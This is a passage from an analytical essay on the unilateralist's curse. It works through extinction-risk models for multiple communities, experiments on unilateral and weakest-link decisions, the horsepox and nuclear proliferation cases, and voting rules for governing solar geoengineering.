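The basic formula also assumes that a disaster in one community reaches all of them. In the earlier example of space settlements, most disasters stayed local, so the first few settlements lowered the chance of extinction before further ones raised it.

Take almost the same figures again, with each community having a 9.9 per cent chance per century of destroying only itself and a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying everybody, so that 1 per cent of disasters spread. The chance that no community survives is

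1 − 0.999^N + 0.099^N.

The first part, 1 − 0.999^N, is the chance that some disaster spreads, and it rises with N. The second part is the chance that every community destroys itself separately, and it falls very quickly as N grows. The table, which assumes communities of equal size, gives the result and two other measures of the danger.

| Communities (N) | Nobody survives | A given person dies | At least 15% of people die |
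|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 10.1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 10.2% | 27% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10.8% | 27% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 18.5% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 67% | 63% |

In this model, the risk of extinction is lowest with three communities, and that number changes slowly with the share of disasters that spread to everyone. If one disaster in ten did, the safest number would be two, with a 2.8 per cent risk of extinction. If one in a thousand did, it would be four, with a 0.05 per cent risk. A few communities provide nearly all the available protection, and each additional one mostly adds another possible source of global harm.

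But the benefit goes to humanity as a whole, and adding communities never lowers a person's own chance of dying. Survivors elsewhere do not help her if her own community destroys itself, and each new community might destroy hers. Somebody who cares most about whether humanity continues will therefore want a few separate communities, but somebody who cares only about avoiding death will see no gain in them.

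Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of people. By that measure, the risk is higher with three communities than with one or a hundred, because losing any one of the three kills a third of humanity. People who disagree about whether a plural world is safer may therefore be disagreeing about what counts as a catastrophe.

The protection also depends on local disasters being independent. If all communities shared the same fate half the time, for example because they relied on the same crop or supplier, the chance of extinction with three communities would be 5.2 per cent instead of 0.4 per cent. Shared causes make it less likely that any community sets off a global harm, but they also remove the backup that separate communities provide against local disasters.

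A reader who replied to Stone made a similar point about backups. If copies of everything valuable exist in many places, people elsewhere can repair the damage to any one of them. Stone agreed, but said that nearly all the dangers on his list either spread by themselves or have unlimited range. The disagreement is about the share of disasters that spread. This share is 1 per cent in the table, but Stone would put it close to 100 per cent for the dangers that concern him.

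Distance might lower that share. In the comments on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, one reader suggested that self-replicating probes leaving in opposite directions at almost the speed of light would separate at nearly twice that speed, so no disaster could travel from one to the other and the risk of extinction could fall permanently to zero. Another reader pointed out that speeds do not add in this way. Two probes that each leave at 70 per cent of the speed of light move apart at about 94 per cent of it, so each stays within the other's reach.

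The expansion of the universe eventually separates the communities. The second reader got an estimate of about 20 billion years from an AI model, and someone in the discussion thought it seemed accurate. The first reader noted that the Local Group, the group of galaxies that includes ours, will lose contact with the rest of the universe in 100 to 150 billion years. After that, a disaster elsewhere could not affect it.

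Once regions are out of reach of one another, having more of them makes it more likely that at least one survives. If each of ten isolated regions had a 90 per cent chance of destroying itself, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one survived, and with a hundred regions it would be almost certain. But the regions would take 20 billion years, or 200 million centuries, to become isolated. For settlements to have an even chance of lasting that long, their combined risk of causing a disaster that reached them all would have to average less than about 3.5 in a billion per century.

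## How people behave when one decision binds everyone

Experiments can test what the models of the unilateralist's curse and the island's dyke assume about how people behave. The subjects are mostly students or members of the public playing for small sums, so the results are better evidence of how people reason than of what a government would do. Two real cases, the rebuilding of a horse virus and the spread of nuclear weapons, are closer to the choices that communities face, but researchers can't rerun them with one detail changed.

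### Acting on private evidence

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments with 1,518 people and three supplementary ones with 847. In each, several people shared a goal but had different information about whether an event would serve it, and any one of them could make the event happen. Some experiments gave imaginary scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. In others, members of the public played games for money.

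People often went ahead when their own information made the act look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But some turned down acts that seemed worthwhile because they did not want to be solely responsible for a bad result. The tendency to go ahead was usually stronger, so people acted too often. When only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, their reluctance to take the blame reduced this excess.

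Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the fifth experiment made for a course, shows how large the mistake can become. A prize is in box A or box B with equal probability. The group opens box A unless at least one member chooses B, in which case it must open B. Each member receives a private hint pointing to one of the boxes. The hint's strength, meaning the chance that it is right, is between 51 and 100 per cent. Members decide in advance how strong a hint towards B must be before they act on it.

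Let t be that threshold. As with the scientists who must decide whether to publish, a member's choice matters only if nobody else has chosen B, and the others' inaction is evidence that the prize is in A. If all strengths from 50 to 100 per cent are equally likely, the best threshold for a group of N to share satisfies

t / (1 − t) = ((2 − t) / t)^(N − 1).

The left side is the odds that a hint of strength t is right. The right side is how many times more likely it is that all the other members hold back if the prize is in A than if it is in B. At the threshold, these two pieces of evidence cancel. The threshold rises quickly with N.

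The thresholds people chose hardly rose with group size. Baldava's approximation of the experimental data starts at 75.8 per cent for a group of three and adds only 0.025 percentage points for each extra member. The table compares the two sets of thresholds and shows how often a group would open the wrong box if everyone used the given threshold.

| Members (N) | Best shared threshold | Wrong box at that threshold | Average threshold people chose | Wrong box at that threshold |
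|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 18% | 76% | 18% |
| 10 | 89% | 11% | 76% | 23% |
| 50 | 97% | 4% | 77% | 47% |

A person deciding alone who followed every hint would be wrong 25 per cent of the time. Groups of three do better, and people's ordinary caution is almost exactly right for them. In a group of fifty, the same caution is little better than tossing a coin, because somebody nearly always has a strong but misleading hint. These figures slightly understate people's errors because they assume that everyone has the average threshold. In Baldava's approximation, thresholds vary widely, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points, and the least cautious members cause most of the errors. Allowing for this variation raises the error rate in a group of ten from 23 to 27 per cent.

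Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar added 4.4 points to the average threshold. In a group of fifty, this lowers the chance of opening the wrong box from 47 per cent to 41, still about ten times the 4 per cent that the best threshold would give. In a group of three, it raises the chance from 18 per cent to 19, because the three wrongly open B less often but also leave more prizes in B unclaimed. Higher stakes made people careful enough to stop a group of three from acting too often, but not nearly careful enough for a group of fifty. Baldava fitted simple curves to somebody else's data, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern, which agrees with what Lewis and colleagues concluded from all their experiments. Nobody knows how much more careful people would be if the stake were a pandemic.

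### Whether the mistake is one of reasoning

Caviola, one of the paper's four writers, lists it on his website with no journal and a different subtitle, "Unilateral decisions arise from failures of reasoning". If the subtitle is correct, the people who acted too often did so because they failed to ask what the others' inaction implied, not because they were reckless or selfish.

Research on the winner's curse supports this reading. In Samuelson and Bazerman's takeover game, a buyer bids for a company whose value only the seller knows. The seller accepts only if the bid is high enough for her, so her acceptance suggests that the company may be worth less than the buyer hoped. Game theorists call a buyer who overlooks this "cursed". *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares experimental subjects' bids in three versions of the game with the bids that cursed and rational buyers would make.

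| Version of the game | Rational bid | Cursed bid | What subjects did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooking the seller's knowledge raises the bid | 3.00 | 3.56 | Bid even more than 3.56 |
| Overlooking it lowers the bid | 1.00 | 0.81 | Bid even less than 0.81 |
| Overlooking it makes no difference | 2.00 | 2.00 | Bid about 2.00 |

In each version, subjects erred in the direction the oversight would lead them, whereas greed or optimism alone would have made them bid too much every time. They also overbid when there was no seller and they turned over a card to learn the company's value, so the cause wasn't misjudging another person. Their overbidding largely disappeared when the experimenters reduced that game to two possible values and presented it as a choice among lotteries, so subjects no longer had to work out what an accepted bid implied.

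This is encouraging, because it is easier to present a choice clearly than to change people's motives. An adviser could explain to a government what would happen if it released aerosols, both if others would have done so anyway and if nobody else would. But the lottery version worked because the experimenters knew the odds and could print them. For a new technology, the adviser would have to guess how many other governments had considered using it and how good their information was.

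Jurors seem to manage this kind of reasoning better. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey found that many jurors voted against their own evidence, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts. The theory also predicts that unanimity will convict more innocent people than majority rule, but they found the opposite. They could explain both results by assuming that jurors usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes.

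Suppose that one vote to acquit is enough to prevent a conviction, and that each of six jurors has evidence that is right 70 per cent of the time. According to the theory, a juror whose evidence points to innocence should vote to convict 65 per cent of the time, and the jury would then convict an innocent defendant 19 per cent of the time. If jurors with evidence of innocence instead vote to convict only half the time, and those with evidence of guilt mistakenly vote to acquit one time in ten, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant falls to 6 per cent.

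Slips therefore protect the defendant when one vote can block a conviction, but they make an act more likely when one vote can cause it. If six communities all correctly decided not to release a pathogen, but each had an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing it anyway, the chance of a release would be 47 per cent.

Later work with larger juries and a stricter standard of reasonable doubt found results similar to those of the box game. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports that people vote strategically, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. So some people allow for their position, but not by enough.

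### Weakest-link games in the laboratory

When people share a defence, the danger is that they do too little. Hirshleifer, who devised the island of Anarchia, tested its logic in experiments. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987) predicted that free-riding would be least common when only the smallest contribution counts, more common when contributions are added together, and most common when only the largest counts. The results strongly confirmed this when players chose one after another. When players all chose at once, they made only partial progress towards the best outcome.

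The number of players turned out to matter a great deal. The standard experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, who had students at Texas A&M University choose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each student's payoff in a round was

$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort).

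Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. As on the dyke, any common level of effort is an equilibrium, and every student is best off when they all choose 7.

In groups of 14 to 16 this good outcome never lasted. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that first choices were widely spread and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72 per cent of the students had dropped to an effort of 1. Telling students what every member had chosen, instead of just the lowest choice, seems to have made little difference. Pairs behaved differently, and students who kept the same partner mostly raised their effort to 7.

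The confidence a player needs in the others explains much of the gap. If the others choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. A player with one partner must therefore be more than 50 per cent sure that the partner will choose 7, while a player with 14 others who choose independently must be more than 95 per cent sure of each.

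The experimenters then made effort free for the same large groups. By the fifth round, 96 per cent of the students were choosing 7. When effort cost money again, it fell faster than before, and 84 per cent of the students reached the lowest level within five rounds. They had seen almost everybody choose 7 only when it was free, so they had learned little about who would pay for it. A community could likewise learn little about what others would give up from a treaty whose members promise only what they were already doing.

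In 2006, the economist Roberto Weber published a way to avoid the collapse. He started with small groups, which coordinate easily, and gradually added newcomers who knew how the group had behaved so far. Some of the large groups grown this way kept up a high level of effort, while groups that started large did not. This suggests that a safety agreement among many communities is more likely to last if a few begin it and others join after they have seen it work. However, the newcomers in his experiment had a reliable record of what the group had done, which communities that keep their laboratories secret can't offer.

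### When nobody knows how much is enough

In these experiments people knew exactly what each level of effort would bring, but communities trying to prevent a pandemic don't know how strict their precautions have to be. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports an experiment on this kind of uncertainty with 580 students in Vienna, who played in groups of ten. Each student had 20 tokens and could give any number of them to a common pot. If the pot fell short of a threshold, every member of the group lost €15.

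Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to give at least the threshold amount. Under the sum rule, the group's total had to reach ten times that amount, so larger contributions could make up for smaller ones. Some groups knew that the threshold was 15 tokens per person, while others knew only that it was between 10 and 20. Everyone played once without communicating, then again in a new group after making non-binding pledges about how much they would give. The table gives the average chance that a group reached the threshold.

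| Rule | Threshold known, no pledges | Threshold known, pledges | Threshold between 10 and 20, no pledges | Threshold between 10 and 20, pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 30% | 90% | 2% | 15% |
| Sum | 30% | 60% | 37% | 50% |

When students knew the threshold and could talk, the weakest-link groups did better than any others, as the hopeful theory predicts. They did much worse when the threshold was uncertain. Even when they knew it was between 14 and 16, their chance of success was only 46 per cent with pledges, while groups under the sum rule reached 74 per cent.

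Average contributions hardly changed, so the failure came from a small minority. With an uncertain threshold, 5 per cent of the students under the weakest-link rule gave nothing. If one person in twenty does that, about 40 per cent of ten-person groups will contain at least one such person. In the experiment, 40 per cent of the groups had no chance of reaching even the lowest possible threshold, so the other members' contributions were wasted.

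Pledges helped because most students kept them. Under the weakest-link rule, 77 per cent gave exactly what they had promised when the threshold was known, and 51 per cent did so when it was uncertain. Students were also more likely to keep their promises if others had made similar ones.

Earlier experiments by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had different results. In their version of the sum rule, success fell from 80 per cent to 7 per cent when the threshold became uncertain. Their players pledged almost as much as those in Vienna but gave only about half of what they had promised. One possible reason is that they played five practice rounds first and may have seen others break their word. Pledges without enforcement therefore seem to work while people trust them, but that trust may not last long once people see pledges broken.

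### Horsepox

The rebuilding of the horsepox virus is one of the clearest recent real-world cases of a single group making a choice for everybody. In 2017 it became known that a team at the University of Alberta, led by the virologist David Evans, had made the virus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. The team published its work in January 2018. Horsepox is not a serious danger to people, and the researchers hoped that it would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. But it is closely related to smallpox, and critics feared that similar methods would help somebody recreate smallpox, which governments had eradicated.

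In *Horsepox synthesis*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked whether the synthesis of horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He imagined one scientist in 100 deciding to pursue research that should be left alone. *It Only Takes One*, by Joshua Lewis and his colleagues, also opens with the horsepox case, because a single team could impose publication on everyone else.

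The case fits the model well in one respect, since nobody can take back a published method, but less well in others. The model requires several groups to have considered the act and declined it, and Lewis and colleagues say only that other researchers "might have refrained". Few teams may have had both the skill and an interest in horsepox. A drug company also paid for the work, so the team probably had motives besides the common good, though that would not make its judgement dishonest.

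It is also unclear whether publication did harm. In eight years, nobody is known to have used the method to make smallpox. Scientists had already built poliovirus from chemicals, and publication showed any government that doubted it that the same could be done with a much larger virus. These are weak reasons to think V, the value of the act to everyone, might have been positive, because somebody could still misuse the method.

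Journals agreed to screen dangerous papers, but the work was still published. When each journal does its own screening, the effect is like that of the single-actor rule, because an author rejected by one journal can submit to another, and the paper is published if any editor thinks its benefits outweigh its risks.

### Nuclear weapons

The record on the spread of nuclear weapons looks much better. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that in the 1970s the United States might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had them. Four countries had them at the time. In 2026 nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not officially admit it. South Africa built a handful of bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory in the 1990s.

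The difference matters if each nuclear state adds to the danger. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance per century of causing a global catastrophe, the total risk would be 8.6 per cent with nine states and 22 per cent with twenty-five.

Few of the governments that held back from building nuclear weapons did so for the reason Bostrom and colleagues recommend, which is that others' inaction suggests an act is harmful. They were thinking mainly of their own security, and other countries gave them reasons not to build the bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, nearly all the world's states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. In return they get access to civil nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Alliances gave countries such as West Germany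 and Japan American protection without a bomb of their own. In the 1970s the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for defence, to abandon secret weapons programmes.

Cost probably explains most of the remaining cases. Making the plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb takes large plants that few countries could afford and that inspectors or satellites may notice. Many of the treaty's members could not have built a bomb in 1970 and had no enemy to use it on, so they gave up little by signing. The number of signatures therefore overstates the treaty's own effect.

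The three causes are hard to separate because they usually came together. West Germany, for example, had an ally's protection and also signed the treaty. But the exceptions give some evidence of how much each cause mattered. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and each had a dangerous neighbour and no ally whose guarantee it fully trusted. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq and Libya ran secret programmes while they were members. The treaty was not enough for governments that badly wanted the bomb. It seems to have done more for the others, because inspections gave each government an assurance that the Texas students lacked, that its neighbours were not building a bomb.

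Strong states also enforced nuclear restraint. A community in Kukathas's archipelago would have no powerful ally to protect it or threaten to withdraw protection, and a technology that needed no rare material would give inspectors much less to look for. The nuclear record is good evidence that many independent states can refrain from acquiring a dangerous weapon for decades, but only where a few strong states want them to and can tell whether they are complying.

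Some of these supports have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members failed to agree on a final statement at their 2015 and 2022 review conferences. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites, although Iran was a member of the treaty, because they did not trust inspections to keep it from building a bomb. In January 2023 the president of South Korea, an American ally, said his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from the North grew. South Korea has the money and the reactors to do it, so if it stopped trusting American protection, only the treaty and the fear of sanctions would hold it back.

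## Voting and veto rules that change the odds

Outside pressure, guarantees and inspections have limited the number of states able to use a nuclear weapon. Communities that already have a dangerous technology could instead agree that none of them will use it until enough of the others approve. A vote pools what the communities know, which doesn't happen when a community privately raises its own threshold for using the technology. How much a vote helps depends on how many communities must approve.

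### Counting both kinds of error

A rule that demands more approvals stops more harmful acts, but it stops more good ones too. Suppose five communities judge an act independently, each with a 15.9 per cent chance of being wrong, as in the earlier examples where V is −1 or +1. If three must approve, a harmful act goes ahead when at least three of them misjudge it. The chance of that is

10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵,

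which is 3.1 per cent. The table gives the results for all five rules, from the single-actor rule to a veto for everybody.

| Approvals needed (of 5) | Harmful act (V = −1) goes ahead | Good act (V = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 81.9% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 42.2% |

Requiring a second approval is the best tradeoff, because it removes more than two thirds of the danger and blocks almost no good acts. Requiring a fifth is the worst, because it lowers a risk that is already tiny and blocks about half the good acts that would have passed with four.

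Under a majority rule, adding communities makes it less likely that a bad idea is approved. If 15 communities are each right 75 per cent of the time, a majority of them approves a bad idea about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with a 98.7 per cent chance that at least one approves it when any community can act alone. If each community has a veto, adding communities makes it more likely that a good act is blocked. Fifteen communities that are each right about 84 per cent of the time would all approve a good act only 7.5 per cent of the time.

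### When harm outweighs benefit

A bare majority suits cases where the two errors are equally bad, which is hardly true of an act that might cause a global catastrophe. Let c be the harm a bad act would do divided by the benefit of a good one, and suppose that before anyone votes the act is equally likely to be either. A favourable judgement from a community with accuracy a multiplies the odds that the act is good by a/(1 − a). An unfavourable judgement divides them by the same number. If k of N communities are in favour, each opponent cancels one supporter, which leaves a margin of 2k − N. The odds that the act is good are then

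(a / (1 − a))^(2k − N),

and going ahead is worthwhile on average if these odds are greater than c.

If a is 84 per cent, a/(1 − a) is 5.3. When c is 1,000, a margin of three votes is too small because it gives odds of only 149 to 1, but a margin of five is enough because it gives about 4,200 to 1. A margin of five requires all the votes in a group of five communities, or ten votes in a group of 15.

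| Harm of a bad act relative to the benefit of a good one (c) | Votes needed of 5 | Votes needed of 15 | Votes needed of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 51 |
| 10 | 4 | 9 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 53 |
| 1,000,000 | never enough | 12 | 55 |

Most constitutions express a supermajority as a share of the votes, such as two thirds. When voters may make honest mistakes about a matter of fact, the margin matters more than the share. When c is 1,000, the share needed falls from 100 per cent to 67 and then to 52 as the group grows, while the margin needed stays at five votes.

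A larger group also blocks fewer good acts and passes fewer harmful ones. If an act needs ten votes out of 15, a good one passes 98 per cent of the time and a harmful one about once in 70,000 times. If five communities must agree unanimously, a good act passes 42 per cent of the time and a harmful one once in 10,000 times.

The number of votes needed also depends on the starting odds. If nine proposals out of ten are harmful, the odds from the vote must exceed 9,000 instead of 1,000. Five communities could then never approve anything, and 15 would need 11 votes. Under the same formula, the single-actor rule is best for five communities if missing a good act is more than 149 times as bad as going ahead with a harmful one. That might be true of an untested remedy for an epidemic that was killing everyone.

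Another advantage of setting the threshold this way is that communities have no reason to vote against their own judgement. Under the ten-of-15 rule, a community's vote matters only if nine of the others are in favour and five against. Those votes give odds of about 790 to 1, just short of 1,000, so the community's own judgement settles the matter and it should vote as it thinks. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors had a reason to vote against their evidence because unanimity required more agreement than the stakes justified.

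### Shared errors

The formula treats every vote as a separate piece of evidence, but communities that read the same study may all repeat its mistake. The next table applies two patterns of shared mistakes described earlier to the five communities. In the first, all five hold the same view half the time, and in the second, half of each community's error comes from evidence that they all use.

| How the five communities err | Harmful act wins a majority | Harmful act wins all five votes | Good act wins all five votes | Odds that an act with all five votes is good |
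|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3.1% | 0.01% | 42% | 4,200 to 1 |
| Same view half the time | 9.5% | 7.9% | 63% | 8 to 1 |
| Half of every error shared | 10.6% | 1.5% | 59% | 39 to 1 |

When c is 1,000, a unanimous vote of the five is no longer enough under either pattern of shared error. Adding voters cannot fix this, because under both patterns a majority will still approve the harmful act about 8 per cent of the time, however many communities vote.

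If communities sometimes all follow one source, a divided vote can be better evidence than a unanimous one. If they all follow one source half the time, a vote of 15 to 0 gives odds of only about 6 to 1 that the act is good, because they most likely all copied the same view. A vote of 10 to 5 shows that they judged for themselves, so it gives the full 4,200 to 1. A voting body would therefore benefit from collecting each member's estimate before the members hear one another's.

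### Solar geoengineering and the free driver

Bostrom and colleagues imagined twenty nations considering the use of sulphate aerosols, the best-known form of solar geoengineering, which cools the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions do the same temporarily. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth's surface by about half a degree over the next year or two.

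Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, cites an estimate that deliberately cooling the planet would cost around $8 billion a year. At that price, he argues, any determined country with even a medium-sized economy could do it alone if nobody stopped it. He calls the country that wants the most cooling and imposes it on everybody else a "free driver", in contrast to the free riders who hinder cuts in carbon emissions.

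In Weitzman's model, each nation has a preferred amount of cooling. Each unit above that amount causes each of its citizens a loss of λ, and each unit below it causes them a loss of 1 − λ. He proves that the amount with the lowest total loss is the one that survives a vote in which any increase needs the approval of a share λ of the voters and any decrease needs a share 1 − λ. He suggests, "somewhat arbitrarily", that too much cooling is three times as bad as too little. That makes λ three quarters, so raising the amount takes three quarters of the votes and lowering it takes one quarter.

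Take five nations of equal size that want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8 tenths of a degree of cooling.

| Cooling (tenths of a degree) | Total cost to the five nations | Share of votes for more cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 3.25 | 60% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 40% |
| 3 | 5.75 | 20% |
| 8 | 19.5 | 0% |

With no rule, the nation that wants the highest level chooses 8, at six times the lowest possible cost. Under Weitzman's rule, 80 per cent vote to go from 0 to 1, which is enough, but only 60 per cent want to go further, which is not. The vote therefore stops at 1, the level with the lowest cost.

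This rule requires a share of the votes, while the earlier formula requires a margin, because Weitzman assumes that voters are never mistaken. They want different things, so a vote against cooling shows that somebody would be worse off, however many others vote in favour. The two rules give very different results when the stakes are high. If too much cooling were 1,000 times as bad as too little, λ would be 99.9 per cent, and any one of 101 equal nations could block an increase. If the same nations wanted the same thing and disagreed only about the facts, 53 votes would be enough. Real opponents of cooling have both kinds of reason. A government may doubt that the particles are safe and also know that its own farmers would lose rain.

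The quarter of voters who can lower the amount would need to do so gradually. Particles stay in the stratosphere for only 12 to 18 months, and IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) describes the "termination shock" that could follow if people stopped releasing them after decades of cooling. The warming that the particles had hidden would return too fast for ecosystems or societies to adapt. Weitzman's model doesn't include time, so it treats a sudden stop and a gradual one alike.

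Voters would also share many of their errors. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) reports that a wide range of climate models agree that particles could start to cool the planet within months, but in some regions they disagree even about whether rainfall would rise or fall. In *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, Roberts (2026) interviewed Dakota Gruener, whose research group Reflective has catalogued the gaps in this science, including a factor-of-two disagreement about the basic physics of the particles. If the models that most governments consult were wrong in the same direction, a three-quarters majority would be weaker evidence than it looked.

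### Free drivers in the laboratory

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested whether people would behave like free drivers. In Bologna, 144 students played in teams of two and heard nothing about the climate. In the main game, six teams each chose how much to produce, and the total applied to all of them. Two teams had an ideal total of 2, two had 6 and two had 10. A team lost 10 points for every unit between the total and its ideal, and 4 points for every unit it produced.

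The best total for the group was 6. The average total was 9.8, almost exactly the 10 that some teams would have chosen alone, and those teams produced most of it. Together, the six teams earned 82 per cent of the possible maximum, and those with the highest ideal total earned 65 per cent more than those with the lowest.

In half the sessions, teams could also undo one another's production, as countries might by releasing particles that warm the planet. The average total was then 5.97, close to the ideal of 6, but totals varied widely. Groups reached exactly 6 in only 4.4 per cent of rounds, while they ended at zero or below in about 23 per cent and at 15 or above in about 16 per cent. Earnings fell to 34 per cent of the maximum, half of what theory predicted. This was much worse than in the sessions where nobody could counteract the free driver.

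A simple majority vote would have chosen 6 in this game, because only two of the six teams wanted more and only two wanted less. The experiment did not include a vote, so it is evidence for the problem but does not test Weitzman's remedy. The other teams could retaliate against a free driver only through their own production choices. Abatayo and colleagues suggest that in reality, other forms of retaliation, such as military action, might restrain a free driver.

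### Would one country really act alone?

Horton (2011), in *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism*, argues that the fear of one country using geoengineering alone is "largely misplaced". He thinks those who hold it assume the danger without examining what states would face, and that international pressures are more likely to push governments towards cooperation.

Horton (2025), in *New Paper on US, China, and Big Geoengineering*, summarises research with Wake Smith and David Keith on a programme to cool the Earth by 1°C by mid-century. The programme would need a hundred or more specialised aircraft. Only ten states have the technical capacity to build them, and only the United States and China could continue the programme against strong opposition. Douglas MacMartin, a geoengineering researcher at Cornell University, replied that ten was too many, because Canada, India and Brazil do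 not make aircraft engines and other countries could refuse to sell them engines.

These counts matter for the unilateralist's curse. For an act whose V is −1, going from Bostrom and colleagues' twenty nations to ten cuts the chance that at least one goes ahead from 97 per cent to 82, and going to two cuts it to 29. Horton's argument therefore implies that the danger is smaller but still present. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 another researcher also found that rogue players were unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

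So far nobody has cooled the planet on purpose, which fits Horton's view. But nobody has built the aircraft needed to do it either, so the absence of a rogue programme is weak evidence about what governments would do if they had them.

Private firms have moved faster than governments. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) describes two of them. Make Sunsets, a small American company, sells "cooling credits" to pay for weather balloons that carry sulphur dioxide, in amounts far too small to affect the climate. Former Israeli government physicists helped found the other company, Stardust, in 2023. It is developing its own reflective particles and a way to spread them from aircraft. Young (2026) reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that the company has raised $75 million and wants governments as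 its customers. Stardust planned to begin outdoor experiments in April 2026.

Governments have mostly paid for research or argued about rules. In 2025 a British state agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments, while Florida made it a felony to release substances into the air to change the weather, the climate or the sunlight. The UN Environment Assembly has adopted neither of the two resolutions that countries proposed on cooling the climate. Green reports in *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream* that Switzerland pushed for UN regulation without success, and that a working paper from the UN Environment Programme called the technology a last resort. More than 250 researchers, advocates and funders who met in Reykjavik in October 2026 were still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment, according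 to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

### Who votes

A vote among the countries able to cool the planet would be easy to organise, because there are few of them. Bostrom and colleagues count this as an advantage, but they also describe a case in which such a vote seems wrong. Three agents could carry out a project, and two of them favour it. The project would affect millions of other people, almost all of whom think it harmful. A majority vote among the three would approve the project against the wishes of nearly everyone affected.

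The short list also leaves out communities that decided against building the means to act, which can bias a vote severely. If a hundred communities considered an act whose V is −1, about 16 would wrongly approve of it. If only those 16 developed the technology, every community able to use it would vote for the act.

Letting everybody vote can make the majority less accurate if some voters know much less than others. Suppose a hundred communities that are each right 55 per cent of the time join the five that are each right 84 per cent of the time. If all votes count equally, the majority is right about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the five alone. The formula suggests weighting each vote by ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is the voter's accuracy. Each newcomer would then have about an eighth as much weight as one of the five, and its small amount of knowledge would help. But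 someone would have to measure every community's accuracy, and an untried technology has no record to measure it from. The weighting also makes no sense for the part of the question about what people want, because those who would lose their rain are the experts on that.

Weitzman gives each country votes in proportion to its population. India and China have about 35 per cent of the world's people, so together they could block any increase in cooling or force a decrease. If each of the UN's 193 members had one vote instead, any 49 could block an increase, including the 49 smallest, which have less than 1 per cent of the world's people. The three-quarters rule would therefore protect very different minorities depending on how votes were allocated, and countries would know which minority they belonged to before they agreed to the rule.

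### Communities that refuse the vote

A voting rule restrains only those who accept it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to follow a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote too, but will go ahead with the project whatever the result.

If all five accepted the rule, a harmful project would proceed 3.1 per cent of the time. With one holdout the risk is 17 per cent, and with two it is 34 per cent. Any of h holdouts can still act alone, so the risk is at least 1 − (1 − e)^h however sensibly the rest vote. If ten communities out of a hundred refuse the rule, the risk is at least 82 per cent. The real figure would probably be higher, because the communities most confident in a project have the most reason to refuse a vote on it.

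Bostrom and colleagues think it may be unfair to let the fifth nation vote on a decision that will not bind it, and that excluding it might encourage nations to accept the rule. In this model, letting it vote makes no difference to whether the project goes ahead. If the fifth nation is in favour, the project happens anyway. If it is against, three of the other four must approve, which is the same majority they would need without it. The four can therefore decide whether to let it vote purely on grounds of fairness and incentives.

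Weitzman asks why a country would give up its freedom to act and says he does "not have a good answer". He does see one advantage over climate treaties, since cooling is so cheap that countries need not first argue over who pays. But the free driver still loses by joining. In the example of five nations, the one that wants 0.8 degrees of cooling loses nothing if it acts alone and 1.75 under the voting rule. The other four gain a total of 18, so they could easily pay it to join.

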